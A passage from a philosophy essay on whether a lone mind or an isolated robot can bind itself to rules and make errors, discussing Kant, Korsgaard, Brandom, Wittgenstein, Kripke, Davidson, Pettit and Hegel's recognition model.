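The model, however, has a weaker and a stronger version. In *Modernity and Language*, Brandom (2019) distinguishes the view that acknowledgement is necessary for an authority to bind someone from the view that attitudes are sufficient to create obligations. One person's consent, for example, is necessary for a marriage but not sufficient, because the other person has to consent too. On this model, a lone mind can bind itself only if the stronger version is true and its own acknowledgement is enough.

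### Whatever seems right

Suppose a novelist resolves to work every morning. On Friday she gets up at eleven, reads the newspaper until noon, and decides that reading it counts as work. On the autonomy model, the resolution binds her because she takes it to bind her. Suppose it also requires only what she takes it to require. Then she has kept it, because she thinks she has. She would also have kept it by going back to sleep, if she had thought sleeping was work. Since she could not have broken the resolution, making it did not bind her to anything.

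The novelist's resolution raises the same problem as the diarist's sign. Brandom's solution is to separate a commitment's force from its content. The novelist can have authority over whether she has committed herself to working, but not over what counts as working.

Kant separated the choice to make a judgment from what the judgment commits a person to. It is up to Anna whether to judge that the coin is copper, but once she has done so, she can't choose its melting point. Brandom complains that Kant assumes people have concepts with settled content and says very little about where these concepts come from. He compares this gap to the problem that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. On Brandom's reading, Hegel filled it by giving other people authority over the content of each person's commitments.

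But the objection shows only that something other than the novelist's present opinion has to fix the content. If Lewis is right about natural kinds, or Burge about perception, some contents are fixed without a community. Their theories explain how a lone mind could be wrong but not why it should care. The autonomy model seems to supply that reason, since on that model a standard gains authority over a mind that acknowledges it. Their theories, in turn, seem to supply what the model lacks, which is a way to fix the standard's content independently of the mind's present opinion.

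Even if they fit together, the novelist still decides whether the resolution binds her, and on Friday she might decide it no longer does. Thomas Hobbes used this point in *Leviathan* (1651) to argue that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes wrote that nobody can be bound to himself, since "he that can bind, can release".

The duty to keep one's commitments consistent does not bind the novelist to the resolution, because the novelist can restore consistency either by getting up earlier or by dropping the resolution, and dropping it is easier. Graves (2020) argues in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that consistency is too weak to explain obligation in general. He uses Kant's example of a man who makes a false promise to get a loan. The man may carry out his plan with perfect consistency, but he still ought not to do it.

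Kant's stronger answer was that some commitments are not optional. He held that anyone who acts for reasons has implicitly accepted that rational beings have a dignity she must respect. The best-known recent attempt to show how this could be true starts from an individual's need to decide what to do.

### Korsgaard on reflection and identity

In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard considers someone who faces a hard moral demand, such as sharing decisions with people whose intelligence and integrity she doubts, or even giving up her life. A scientific account of why people have moral feelings would not help this person, because she wants to know whether she really has to do what morality demands.

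Korsgaard's answer begins with our ability to reflect on our impulses. A frightened animal just runs, but a person can notice her fear and ask whether it is a reason to run. She then needs some principle for deciding which impulses to treat as reasons. Korsgaard thinks this principle comes from a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself, such as "mother", "nurse" or "friend". A tired nurse may want to go home at the end of her shift, but if a patient has just collapsed, she can't leave and still think of herself as a good nurse. Korsgaard holds that obligations come from what our identities forbid, and that someone who violates an identity that matters deeply to her loses her integrity and, in a sense, stops being who she is.

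Most practical identities are optional; a nurse, for example, can retire. But a reflective being with no practical identity would have no reasons, and so could not act. The need for some identity comes from being human. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts must therefore value her own humanity, and in the end other people's too. As Björnsson (2005) explains her view, this makes the norm unconditional for any being that tries to determine its own actions, because such a being can't opt out.

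In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard illustrates what an agent loses by having no principles with the example of Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then enters a shop to look for a book he saw in the window, but meets a friend and leaves for a bar before he finds it. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without a drink, in too much pain to study. Jeremy has followed every impulse and achieved nothing. Korsgaard thinks that if someone always lived like this, there would be only impulses and no agent choosing between them. In her view, to will something, one has to be ready to act on the same principle in similar cases, unless one finds a good reason to revise it.

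This is also her reply to Hobbes's argument, which G. A. Cohen put to her in his commentary on the lectures. The novelist may repeal her resolution for a reason. But if she repealed her resolutions every time the bed was warm, she would not have a will, and so could not make resolutions.

This reply is good, but it shows only that she must keep some of her resolutions. She could drop this one on a whim and remain as unified as most people are. Korsgaard allows that a bad action can still be an action, as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, so one lapse does not destroy the agent. But if each lapse does so little damage, it is hard to see how the threat of losing her unity could oblige the novelist to get up this Friday. Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, doubts two steps in Korsgaard's argument from the idea of action to the moral law.

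Cohen raised a different problem with the example of a Mafioso who values himself as a man of strength and honour. This identity seems to oblige him to carry out a killing he has promised to commit. Korsgaard accepted that he has a kind of obligation, but argued that he would give up this identity if he reflected far enough. Her answer depends on the argument about humanity, because without it an identity binds people only to whatever they happen to value.

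David Enoch attacked the whole strategy in his 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency". He asks why, if nobody can be an agent without aiming at unity, anyone should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does things very much like actions but has no such aim. Luca Ferrero and others reply that asking for a reason is already acting as an agent, so nobody can ask the question from outside agency. This seems right about someone who asks, but it has less force against Jeremy, who goes to the bar without ever asking whether he should be more unified.

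A lone mind may also not need to bind itself, because there may simply be facts about what it ought to do. Korsgaard rejects this realist view because she thinks that telling people who doubt their obligations that those obligations exist just repeats the claim they doubt. *The practical turn in ethical theory* (2005) defends a realist response to her challenge. If realism is true, the isolated robot could have obligations it never acknowledged, provided it is the sort of thing that can have reasons.

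### Whether Korsgaard is an individualist

Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, although she might seem to be describing someone who could live entirely alone. She bases this on Wittgenstein's private language argument. To say that a sign means something is to say how one ought to take it. This requires someone to lay down the rule and someone who can obey or disobey it. If the meaning were private, the speaker could not get it wrong. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons, so they can't belong to only one person.

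Her everyday examples are easier to accept than the argument. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will now be ignoring them. When a student asks to see a teacher, the two look for a time that suits them both, and each takes the other's commitments into account.

Joshua Gert argued in 2002 that neither of Korsgaard's arguments from Wittgenstein works. One difficulty is that people can understand a reason without sharing it. Anna may understand exactly why Ben wants to win a race and still try to beat him.

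Even if the argument succeeds, it may not make Korsgaard's view a social one. She finds both necessary roles within a single reflective person, whose thinking self lays down the law and whose acting self obeys or disobeys it. A lifelong Crusoe could have both. His reasons would have to be ones that others could share, just as his signs would have to be ones that others could understand, but nobody would need to actually share the reasons. If a stranger landed and called out to him, he would at once have a reason to answer. On this reading, Korsgaard is an individualist about the source of obligation, although she thinks other people can oblige us as directly as we oblige ourselves. But if she needs actual other people to make Crusoe's thinking self capable of error, she has given up individualism.

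### Owing something to oneself

Kant himself recognized a more exact form of Hobbes's objection in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Whoever imposes an obligation can release the person under it, so if they are the same person, the obligation seems to be no obligation. Kant answered that we regard the person in two ways, as a free being who can impose obligations and as a natural being who is subject to them.

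In 1959, Marcus Singer made the objection into an argument against duties to oneself. If Anna owes Ben twenty pounds, Ben has a claim against her, and anyone who has a claim can waive it. So if Anna owed something to herself, she could waive the claim whenever she liked. But Singer thought that nobody can release herself from an obligation, because an obligation that one could escape at will would not be an obligation. He concluded that nobody can owe anything to herself. Anna may still have duties that *concern* herself, such as a duty to her children to look after her health.

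Daniel Muñoz and Janis Schaab deny that self-release is impossible. In "The Paradox of Duties to Oneself" (2020), Muñoz argues that neither the logic of obligation nor an account of its nature rules it out. Schaab (2021) asks why anyone thought it was impossible. The assumption seems to be that if the novelist could release herself, she could never violate the duty, because she would release herself instead. Schaab argues that this is false, both as a claim about the concept of obligation and as a claim about psychology.

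The novelist's case shows why. On Friday she lies in bed, still thinking that she ought to be at her desk, and doesn't get up. She could have waived her claim but hasn't, just as Ben doesn't waive a debt merely by being the sort of person who might. On Saturday she decides, after some thought, that she writes better in the afternoon, and drops the resolution. Only Friday was a lapse, and Saturday's decision doesn't excuse it, just as someone who cancels a gym membership still owes last month's fee.

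Muñoz and Schaab seem right that duties to oneself are not contradictory. But the novelist can end her resolution by changing her mind, which Anna can't do with her debt to Ben. If an authority must be able to outlast the subject's wish to be rid of it, the novelist passes the binding test only until she decides otherwise.

### Whether an earlier self can hold a later one to a promise

Perhaps the resolution would bind the novelist more firmly if she owed it to her earlier self, who can no longer waive it. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman tries to bind his later self. He will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her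 to.

The young man recruits his wife instead of relying on his own promise. When he asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she is the one who can refuse. Korsgaard, who discusses the case, thinks something has already gone wrong with his will, because he treats his future opinions as an obstacle to overcome rather than as reasons he might have to consider.

Without the wife, the earlier self faces a dilemma. If he and the later self are the same person, the later self can waive the claim. If they are different enough that he can't, the earlier self has tried to bind somebody who never agreed to it. A defender could compare the earlier self to a dying father whose son promises to look after the farm. Many people think the promise still binds the son after the father dies, when the father can no longer release him. But the son made that promise himself, while the later self only remembers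 making his. If the later self identifies with the earlier self who made it, he can waive the claim.

The comparison does show that someone can owe a thing to a person who can no longer demand it. So an earlier self might have a claim on a later one, but can't enforce it. The later self also decides how to interpret what the earlier one did, and may come to see the promise as youthful vanity. Brandom finds this idea in Friedrich Nietzsche, who gave the later stages of a person's life mastery over the significance of what the person did earlier.

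### The robot's rule

On Monday morning the isolated robot writes itself a rule: "Mark a rock S only after readings on two different days." That evening it marks a rock after one reading. On Tuesday it deletes the rule and marks the dark rock after one reading too.

Even if one of the earlier accounts fixes what "reading" and "day" mean for the robot, the line in its memory still has to be a rule that it accepts, not just a setting like the temperature on a thermostat. If the robot just runs whatever its memory contains, it didn't accept a rule on Monday or repeal one on Tuesday. On Korsgaard's account, it would have to be able to consider its inclination to write "S" and ask whether to act on it. It would also need some conception of itself, perhaps as a careful surveyor of rocks, on which to base its answer.

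If the robot can do all that, the mark it made on Monday evening broke a rule it had accepted, and deleting the rule on Tuesday does not change this. The mark on the dark rock broke no rule. The robot's reason for deleting the rule matters. It might have found that second readings always agree with the first, which is a good reason for a careful surveyor to stop taking them. Or it might have found them tedious, which would make it a little more like Jeremy, though one deletion is not enough to make their cases the same.

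The robot could have stored the rule in memory that it couldn't overwrite. It would then have taken two readings of the dark rock, but the rule would have had no more authority. Similarly, a dieter who locks up the biscuits and throws away the key will eat fewer biscuits whether or not she still accepts her diet.

On Wednesday the robot might review Monday's mark, judge it careless, and strike it out, which is a way of answering for what it did. But if it doesn't bother, nobody is in a position to object. Suppose it had promised the two readings to a second robot that was planning to build with the S rocks. The second robot would then have had a complaint on Tuesday, and the first could not have removed that complaint by deleting a line from its own memory.

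## Whether other people supply what the lone rule-follower lacks

A second robot would give the first someone to answer to. Many philosophers make a more basic claim, that without company the first robot could not make mistakes at all. The usual example in this debate is a born Crusoe, who has lived alone on his island since birth.

### The dispute over Crusoe

Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, holds that a person who had always been alone could no more know a language than he could buy and sell. He was replying to Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, commentators on the *Philosophical Investigations*. They thought that when Wittgenstein called following a rule a practice, he meant something a person does repeatedly, not something several people do together. In their view, other people must be able to learn the practice and tell whether someone is doing it correctly, but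 nobody else has to take part in it.

The two sides read the same passages differently. In §243, Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only in monologue, and an explorer who translates what they say. Baker and Hacker take this to show that a language needs no conversation. Malcolm replies that these people could have grown up normally and then joined a monastic order that forbids its members to speak to one another. Wittgenstein also wrote that if people did not agree in what they call "red", language would come to an end. Baker and Hacker think he meant shared language, but Malcolm points out that he didn't write "shared". The wording often favours Malcolm, but even if Wittgenstein held Malcolm's view, he could have been wrong.

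Malcolm argues that a word must have a use independent of what any one speaker does with it, because otherwise the speaker could never use it incorrectly. A born Crusoe's marks have only the use that he gives them. Malcolm supports this with Wittgenstein's examples of a caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall and a thrush that repeats a phrase in its song. We don't say that the thrush has given itself a rule. Similarly, if one chimpanzee scratches a mark in the earth and another scratches a row of them, neither is following a rule. If we also saw one of them teach the other, with rewards and punishments, we might say that the pupil was following a rule.

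The thrush example shows that regularity is not enough, but it does not show that other people supply what is missing. If the caveman looks back along his wall, scrapes off one figure and draws it again, he has done something on his own that the thrush never does.

Baker and Hacker's view faces a different difficulty. They argue that a rule and the acts that accord with it are internally related, so anyone who writes something other than 1,002 after 1,000 is not following the rule "add 2". They conclude that it is a mistake to insert a community's agreement between the rule and the act. But even if "add 2" requires 1,002, the internal relation doesn't explain what makes it true that Crusoe is following "add 2" and not the rule that Wittgenstein's pupil followed.

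Wittgenstein once asked whether the question "Could a solitary person follow a rule?" was like "Can a solitary person carry on a trade?" He left this unanswered. Malcolm thinks the two questions are alike, while Baker and Hacker think they are different. Crusoe can make shoes but can't sell them, because a sale needs a buyer. To decide whether following a rule is more like making shoes or selling them, we have to know what other people would contribute.

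Champlin (1992), in *Solitary rule-following*, thought the two sides could be reconciled and that the trouble came from complexities Wittgenstein had not concerned himself with. One possible reconciliation starts from Wittgenstein's remark that a rule I give myself may be a rule only because it is analogous to what people call a rule in their dealings with each other. Malcolm could then be right that our concept of a rule comes from shared practices, and Baker and Hacker could be right that a Crusoe isolated from birth does something similar enough to count as following a rule. This would settle how to use the word "rule" but not whether Crusoe can make a mistake.

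### The community's own sceptic

Kripke's sceptic challenged the woman who answered 125 with a second rule that fitted everything about her. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, points out that the sceptic can raise the same problem for her whole community. Its members have added only finitely many numbers, and some numbers are too long for any of them to add, so everything they have done to teach and correct one another fits skaddition as well as addition.

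Blackburn also imagines a community in which each member has understood the same lessons differently. Their answers have agreed so far only because nobody has yet asked a question on which their rules diverge. If the sceptic is right about individuals, it is hard to say what makes our own community different from this one. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. A sceptic who asks what makes a person faithful today to the rule she adopted yesterday can also ask what makes one member of a community faithful to the rule another member adopted.

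Agreement would answer the sceptic if being correct just meant agreeing with others. Blackburn gives the example of an orchestra that has no score and whose members think any melody is as good as any other. A player on their own can't play a wrong note. But if the rest of the orchestra is playing notes from the chord of C major, someone who plays C sharp is out of harmony, and the others can complain. Judgements are not like this, because if everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, someone who went on saying 125 would still be right.

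Kripke could accept most of this, because his sceptical solution describes when we may say that someone means addition, without citing a fact that makes it true. Blackburn replies that Crusoe can then use the same solution. Neighbours regard one another as following the same rule, and Crusoe can regard himself as following the rule he followed yesterday. If the neighbours' attitude needs no fact to support it, we need a reason why Crusoe's does. The reason can't be that Crusoe can't distinguish following a rule from seeming to himself to follow one, because on the sceptic's terms a community can't distinguish sharing a rule from seeming to itself to share one either.

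Kripke might answer that people rely on one another, as the customer in his example relies on the grocer. But Crusoe also relies on his own earlier counting. Suppose he scratches a stroke on his cave wall for each jar of water he stores, and uses the tally to plan for the dry season. If he counted differently last month, he may run out of water. So it matters to him whether he meant the same thing by a stroke then as he does now, much as it matters to the customer what the grocer means by "five".

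*Community Rules* (Kloeg 2013) takes up another problem, first raised by Boghossian. Kripke's solution describes how we actually talk about meaning. Even if we always rely on a community when we do so, this shows only that *our* language is not solitary, whereas Kripke needed to show that no language could be. Kloeg keeps the communal solution but argues that a Crusoe isolated from birth can still follow rules, because he belongs to the human community whether or not he has met any of its members. But this makes his ability depend on people he has never heard of, and it doesn't cover the robot, which is not human.

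Kripke may not support the view that communities make rules possible. Knorpp (2015), in *Communalism, correction and nihilistic solitary rule-following arguments*, points out that on Kripke's solution nobody really follows rules, alone or in company, and communities only have a useful substitute for rule-following. Other philosophers say that communities do follow rules, and that correction by others makes this possible although correction by oneself could not. Knorpp thinks they are very unlikely to find an argument that defeats the sceptic for groups but not for individuals.

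Blackburn argues that the sceptic's challenge applies equally to Crusoe and the community. He offers no fact about Crusoe that would satisfy the sceptic, so if the sceptic is right, the challenge succeeds against both.

### When everyone is wrong

If a community's agreement determined what was correct, the whole community could never be wrong. Kripke recognized this problem and denied that the right answer to a sum is by definition the one nearly everyone would give. That definition would repeat the dispositional theory, with the community's dispositions in place of the individual's.

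Malcolm also denies that agreement decides particular cases. A driver who comes to a signpost doesn't stop other motorists to ask which way it points. But if drivers regularly disagreed about which way signposts pointed, the posts would be useless. In his lectures, Wittgenstein imagined people who multiply thousand-digit numbers and get different results even after checking. He said that this would no longer be a calculation. On this view, people must mostly agree for there to be a right answer, but their agreement doesn't determine which answer is right.

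This deals with disagreement that nobody can remove, but a shared mistake is harder to explain. Suppose everyone in a village forgets to carry, as Smith does. They all say that 19 + 19 is 28, and they correct any child who says 38. They agree in what they do, so on Malcolm's view they seem to have a rule. Either 28 is the right answer by their rule, which is not addition, or they mean addition and are all wrong. We can't appeal to the village's agreement to say that they are wrong.

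Now suppose that a villager puts two flocks of 19 sheep in one field and counts 38. If the villagers use sums to predict such counts, their way of adding has failed by a standard of their own. One villager could discover this without telling anyone, and so could a hermit with two flocks.

Kripke's examples mostly concern sums without any objects to count. Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, thinks this is one reason so many philosophers have believed that only a community could answer the sceptic. His own main example is a person counting objects. He accepts most of Kripke's objections to dispositional theories, but denies that they make the community's standards more basic than the individual's. He holds that an isolated Crusoe can count correctly or incorrectly, and defends this without Kripke's shift from asking what makes a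 sentence true to asking when we may assert it.

Azzouni observes that we allow people to make many mistakes without concluding that they don't understand counting. But we do require that they can come to see a mistake as a mistake. A child who is told that she skipped an orange says "Oops" and counts again. If she always counted red objects twice and saw nothing wrong with this when someone explained it, we would doubt that she understood counting.

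Crusoe has nobody to point out his mistakes, but he can check his work against the objects. He counts eleven coconuts and cuts eleven notches in a stick. Later he puts one coconut beside each notch and has a coconut left over, so he looks for what went wrong. The sceptic can object that Crusoe may have meant something strange by "one beside each". The same objection applies to a village shopkeeper checking her stock, however many customers agree with her.

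### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson argued that thought requires other people, but he held that a speaker sets the standard for her own words. She intends her hearer to understand her in a certain way, and if he doesn't, she has failed by that standard. Davidson thought that if the only two speakers in the world spoke Sherpa and English, they could come to understand each other without meaning the same thing by any word. In "The Second Person", he admits that this account does not rule out a first language that only one person understands, because there might be some other way to distinguish meaning something from only seeming to.

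His main argument is about what a response is a response *to*. A child learns to say "table" when she sees a table. Light travels from the table to her eyes, her nerves carry signals to her brain, and she says the word. The table, the light and the signals all cause her to say it. The signals are the most reliable of these causes, since with the right stimulation she would say "table" in an empty room. So we need a reason to say that her word is about tables.

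Davidson thinks that what a child is responding to when she says "table" depends on her teacher. The child and the teacher both find tables similar, and the teacher also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. If we draw a line from each of them to the cause of their response, the lines meet at the table. Davidson calls this triangulation. He thinks that without a second creature there would be no fact about whether the child was responding to the table or to something at the surface of her skin, not merely no way to find out. The teacher also helps settle which aspect of the cause matters by grouping her responses in one way rather than another.

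Davidson thought triangulation also explains where we get the idea of error. Some monkeys have different warning calls for snakes, eagles and lions. A monkey that hears the lion call expects a lion, and occasionally there isn't one. When two creatures' reactions fail to match like this, there is room for the idea that one of them is wrong. According to Davidson, the monkeys don't have this idea because they don't have language. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* explains that he held that nobody can have beliefs without grasping the difference between true and false belief. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and am surprised to find none, I realise that my belief was false. Davidson thought only creatures who communicate could realise this, but he admitted he did not know how to prove it.

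Triangulation probably doesn't pick out a single cause. Suppose Anna and Ben are watching football on television and both shout when someone scores. The match is a common cause of their shouts, but so are the picture on the screen and the light just in front of it. The light is the nearest common cause, yet neither of them is shouting about light. They could establish what they are shouting about by talking, but only if their words were already about one thing and not another.

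Adding a second creature may not supply the idea of error either. Two robots from the same factory could each have the same corroded contact, so that on cold days both write "S" for rocks that are not strongly layered. Neither would ever find a mark that disagreed with its own, which is the experience that was supposed to introduce the idea of error.

Davidson illustrates triangulation with someone bolted to the ground, who can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. Someone free to move could work out the distance alone, by looking at a tree from one place, walking fifty metres, and looking at it again. Davidson says that objectivity needs a different kind of triangulation, with two creatures, but his illustration suggests that one creature might be enough if it compares its own responses at different times.

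### Correction between times

Philip Pettit denies that human beings are "mental loners" who first learn to think by themselves and then make contact with other minds. But the theory of rules he set out in "The Reality of Rule-Following" (1990) gives a lone mind substantial resources for following rules.

Pettit's theory begins with someone who sees a few examples and feels inclined to go on in a certain way. Her inclination can't be the standard by itself, since she would then be right whenever she followed it. But she may find that her inclination today conflicts with yesterday's, or with someone else's. If she assumes that something has interfered with one of them, she can look for the cause and discount any judgement it affected. The rule she is following is then the one that fits her inclination when nothing interferes.

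For example, Anna buys a scarf that looks black in the shop but navy at home. She blames the shop's lighting, rather than concluding that the scarf has changed colour or that it was black in the shop because it looked black there. The next time she buys a scarf, she takes it to the window. Ben could have told her that the first scarf was navy, but she found out without him.

Pettit thinks that human beings depend on one another to follow rules. We follow rules that other people can also identify, and we treat their disagreement as a reason to look for interference. On his view, human beings happen to depend on others in this way, but not every possible thinker must. His theory therefore allows for a Crusoe isolated from birth, whose only disagreements are with himself.

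Blackburn defends a similar Crusoe with an example from Michael Dummett. A Rubik's cube washes up on the island, and a born Crusoe learns to solve it with the help of some rough diagrams. Kripke's point is that we are judging Crusoe by our own criteria. Blackburn replies that we also do this when we say that there is a tree on the island, and the tree doesn't depend on us. Crusoe's technique can succeed or fail, and if he believed that whatever seemed right to him was right, he would soon have to explain why the cube was still unsolved.

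The isolated robot can do something similar with its old log. Suppose that in one warm week it remeasures the rocks it has kept. Of the twelve it marked "S" on cold days, nine now give readings below 5. The rocks it marked on warm days give the same readings as before.

If the robot just replaces the old marks with new ones, it is only deferring to its latest reading, and whatever seems right to it today is still right. On Pettit's account, it has to take the disagreement as a sign that some of the readings were wrong. It might then notice that all the suspect marks date from cold days, and stop trusting readings that it takes in the cold. The next time a rock reads 6 in the cold, the robot can doubt that the rock is an S rock, even though 6 is above the threshold. What seems right to the robot can now differ from what is right, without anyone else's help.

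The robot could instead have blamed the warm days and concluded that the nine rocks were S rocks, and that warm weather had made them look less layered than they were. To choose between these explanations, it needs a check that does not depend on the corroded contact, such as scraping each rock and counting the layers with its gripper. If the counts match the warm readings, it has a reason to blame the cold. The sceptic can also find a strange rule that fits the gripper, but a team of geologists with several instruments would be no better protected from that.

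Davidson would object that the log may not be about rocks. Every reading came through one robot's sensor, so the marks could stand for rocks, for reflected light or for a current in a wire. But the robot can also walk round a rock, shade it and scrape it. The results of these tests have the rock as their common cause, much as the table is the common cause of the child's and the teacher's responses. The tests may even be a better check than a second robot with the same fault. Wittgenstein describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A rival paper would have been a better check because it could go wrong independently of the first, not because more people had read it. The robot needs that kind of independent check, and other people are usually a good source of one, though not the only source.

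Davidson also objects that a machine might recalibrate its sensor after a mismatch without having any idea that it had been wrong, and the log doesn't rule this out. He discusses an example of Donald Weiss's that raises the same question. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks this is strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, and not just startled, he has beliefs and knows that they can be false. But Davidson can't see how a creature without language could have beliefs and know this about them. His doubt is a reason to be careful about what we attribute to Arthur and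 the robot, but it doesn't show that they could not have the idea of error, and Davidson conceded that he had no proof.

Pettit's account therefore gives the robot a better chance than Davidson's of passing the error test. It also helps with the binding test, because the robot itself uses the standard to decide which of its marks to trust, whereas the visiting geologist's standard played no part in what the robot did. But the robot can stop reviewing its log at any time, just as it could delete its own rule.

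### Children who correct a puppet

Children start objecting to other people's mistakes very early. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported two experiments on this with two- and three-year-olds in "The Sources of Normativity" (2008). An experimenter showed each child how to play a simple game, and they played it together. Then a puppet, worked by a second experimenter, asked to join in and made a mistake in the game.

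Children might object to a puppet's action just because it looks odd. The psychologists therefore included control conditions, in which the puppet performed the same action in a context where it was not a mistake. They counted how often children protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it the right way. Both age groups did this more when the action was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did it more explicitly.

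The children were therefore responding to what the action counted as, not only to how it looked. They also applied the rules to a newcomer, so they didn't treat them just as instructions for themselves. This is more than Ginsborg's account required of the child who says "42" after 40.

Children can also enforce rules that don't exist. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported that three-year-olds who had watched an adult do something on purpose, without any sign that it was the right way to do it, objected when someone else did it differently. The children treated the other person as bound by a norm, but no norm was in force, as with Ben and the loan he never made. So a child's protest is not enough to create the rule she thinks she is enforcing.

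These findings do not settle whether the social view is correct, even though the children in the 2008 experiments learned the game from an adult and then enforced it on someone else. Baker and Hacker never denied that people usually learn rules from other people. Children may need teachers to become able to follow rules even if following a rule does not itself involve a teacher, just as a seedling needs light to grow leaves although light is not part of a leaf. A child raised in isolation would not settle the matter either. If she never learned to count, isolation might have damaged her development, so her failure would not show that counting requires a community.

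Using a game as the example also limits what we can conclude. Everyone in the dispute can agree that the rules of an invented game depend on its players. It doesn't follow that the correct count of the coconuts on Crusoe's beach depends on anyone, or that he can miscount them only if other people are around.

The experiments bear more directly on standing, because a child who tells the puppet it made a mistake is holding someone else to a rule. Standing also requires her to answer for her own moves. The psychologists scored how the children responded to the puppet's mistakes, which does not show whether the children would have accepted a correction from the puppet.

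## How mutual recognition is said to create commitments and entitlements

A three-year-old who tells a puppet that it is playing wrongly treats the puppet as bound by a rule. According to G. W. F. Hegel, a person is actually bound only when others treat them as bound, they take themselves to be bound, and both sides accept each other's authority. Hegel set out this idea in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), and Brandom's *Recollection and Recognition* (2019) reconstructs it in terms of normative statuses and attitudes.

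### Who decides what

Suppose Anna tells Ben that she will drive him to the station at eight. She chose to say this, but she cannot decide alone what it commits her to. If she arrives at twenty to nine and says that this is roughly eight, Ben can tell her that she is late. He has the authority to say so because she gave it to him when she gave her word. Her word counts only because Ben treats her as someone who can give it. He would not treat the same offer from her four-year-old son as a commitment.

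Authority is therefore divided between Anna and other people. She decides whether to commit herself, and they "administer", in Brandom's word, what she has committed herself to. Each side has its authority only because the other grants it.

To acknowledge a responsibility is to take oneself to have it, and to attribute one is to take somebody else to have it. On the recognition model, Anna is really responsible for something when

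1. she acknowledges the responsibility,
2. someone else attributes it to her, and
3. she and that person recognise each other.

In the third condition, recognising someone means attributing to them the authority to create statuses through their attitudes, provided that other people's attitudes match. Kant's autonomy model requires only the first condition, so on that model the novelist's resolution is binding even though nobody else knows about it. The loan that Ben misremembered fails the first condition because Anna never acknowledged it.

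The loan that both of them forgot is a harder case, since nobody now acknowledges or attributes the debt. Brandom can say that their attitudes created the debt when Ben handed over the money. He holds that a status, once created, sets the standard for the attitudes that created it, so Anna and Ben can both be wrong about what she owes.

Refusing to acknowledge a duty does not necessarily let someone escape it under the first condition, because Brandom allows that people can acknowledge a responsibility implicitly, just by thinking, talking and acting on purpose. His earlier book *Making It Explicit* (1994) relied on a weaker requirement, that a person had done something that entitled others to hold him responsible. For example, a man who took the "queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer had joined the army, whether or not he knew what the coin meant. Brandom now thinks that this is an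 important sense of "responsible", but not the full one.

Kant's account also involves other people, who have a duty to respect a rational being's authority to bind herself. But for Kant, she has this authority whether or not anyone respects it. For Hegel, other people's respect is part of what gives her the authority. He writes that "action by one side only would be useless", so neither Anna nor Ben can create it alone.

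### The master and the servant

Hegel describes what happens when recognition goes only one way. Two people each want the other's recognition without returning it. They fight, and the one who gives in to save his life becomes the servant, while the other becomes the master. The master claims authority without responsibility, as if thinking he is entitled to something were enough to make him entitled to it.

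Suppose the master announces that the servant will have Sundays off. On Sunday he sends the servant to fetch water and declares that fetching water counts as a day off. Because the servant has no authority to disagree, nothing the master does could break his word, so he has not really given it. The novelist had the same problem when she decided that reading the newspaper was work. Brandom concludes that the master cannot commit himself to anything definite, because that would require letting someone else judge whether he had kept the commitment.

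The master does not get the authority he wanted, either. The servant calls him master, but this cannot give him authority because he does not regard the servant as someone whose opinion counts. The servant's obedience shows only that the master is stronger. Hobbes had based God's right to command on irresistible power, and Locke had based it on God's having created us. Brandom reads Hegel's story of the master and servant as a criticism of this way of thinking, in which obligations come from a superior's commands.

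The story shows that the master needs somebody who can hold him to account, but that person could be another master rather than the servant. On this model, two slave owners who lend each other money can have real debts even if neither recognises anyone who works for him.

Brandom thinks Kant's self-governing individual is the most enlightened version of the master. She claims authority only over herself, but still claims that her attitude alone can create a commitment. The isolated robot does the same when it writes itself a rule on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday.

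### Why rules and regularities are not enough

Brandom already held a social view of norms in *Making It Explicit*, where he gave two arguments against other accounts. In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) explains both arguments and then uses them against Brandom's own account.

The regress argument starts from a problem faced by the teacher in Wittgenstein's example, whose every explanation of a rule needs explaining in turn. If every correct performance depended on an explicit rule, nobody could ever perform correctly. Brandom concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do, before anyone can state them.

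Brandom argues that a norm cannot just be whatever people regularly do, because any finite record of behaviour fits many regularities, as with Kripke's "quus". Whatever someone does next, we can choose a regularity that it fits. This gerrymandering argument takes its name from the American practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. For example, the green things that people have called "green" so far were also "grue", Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. Brandom also rejects an appeal to dispositions, because of Kripke's error objection.

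Brandom extends the gerrymandering argument to punishment. Suppose a group beats anyone who misuses the word for green. The record of its beatings also fits many patterns, so the beatings enforce no single regularity. He concludes that we must describe a practice in normative terms from the start, as one whose members take each other to be committed and entitled to things.

The gerrymandering argument is weaker than Brandom needs it to be. If Lewis is right that some properties are more natural than others, or Millikan is right about biological purposes, there is a reason to prefer green to grue that does not depend on anyone treating anyone as committed. Hattiangadi thinks that Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts his opening chapter, which contains both arguments, among the least satisfactory parts of the book. The arguments motivate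 Brandom's account, but it has to be judged by how well it works.

### A penny and a magnet

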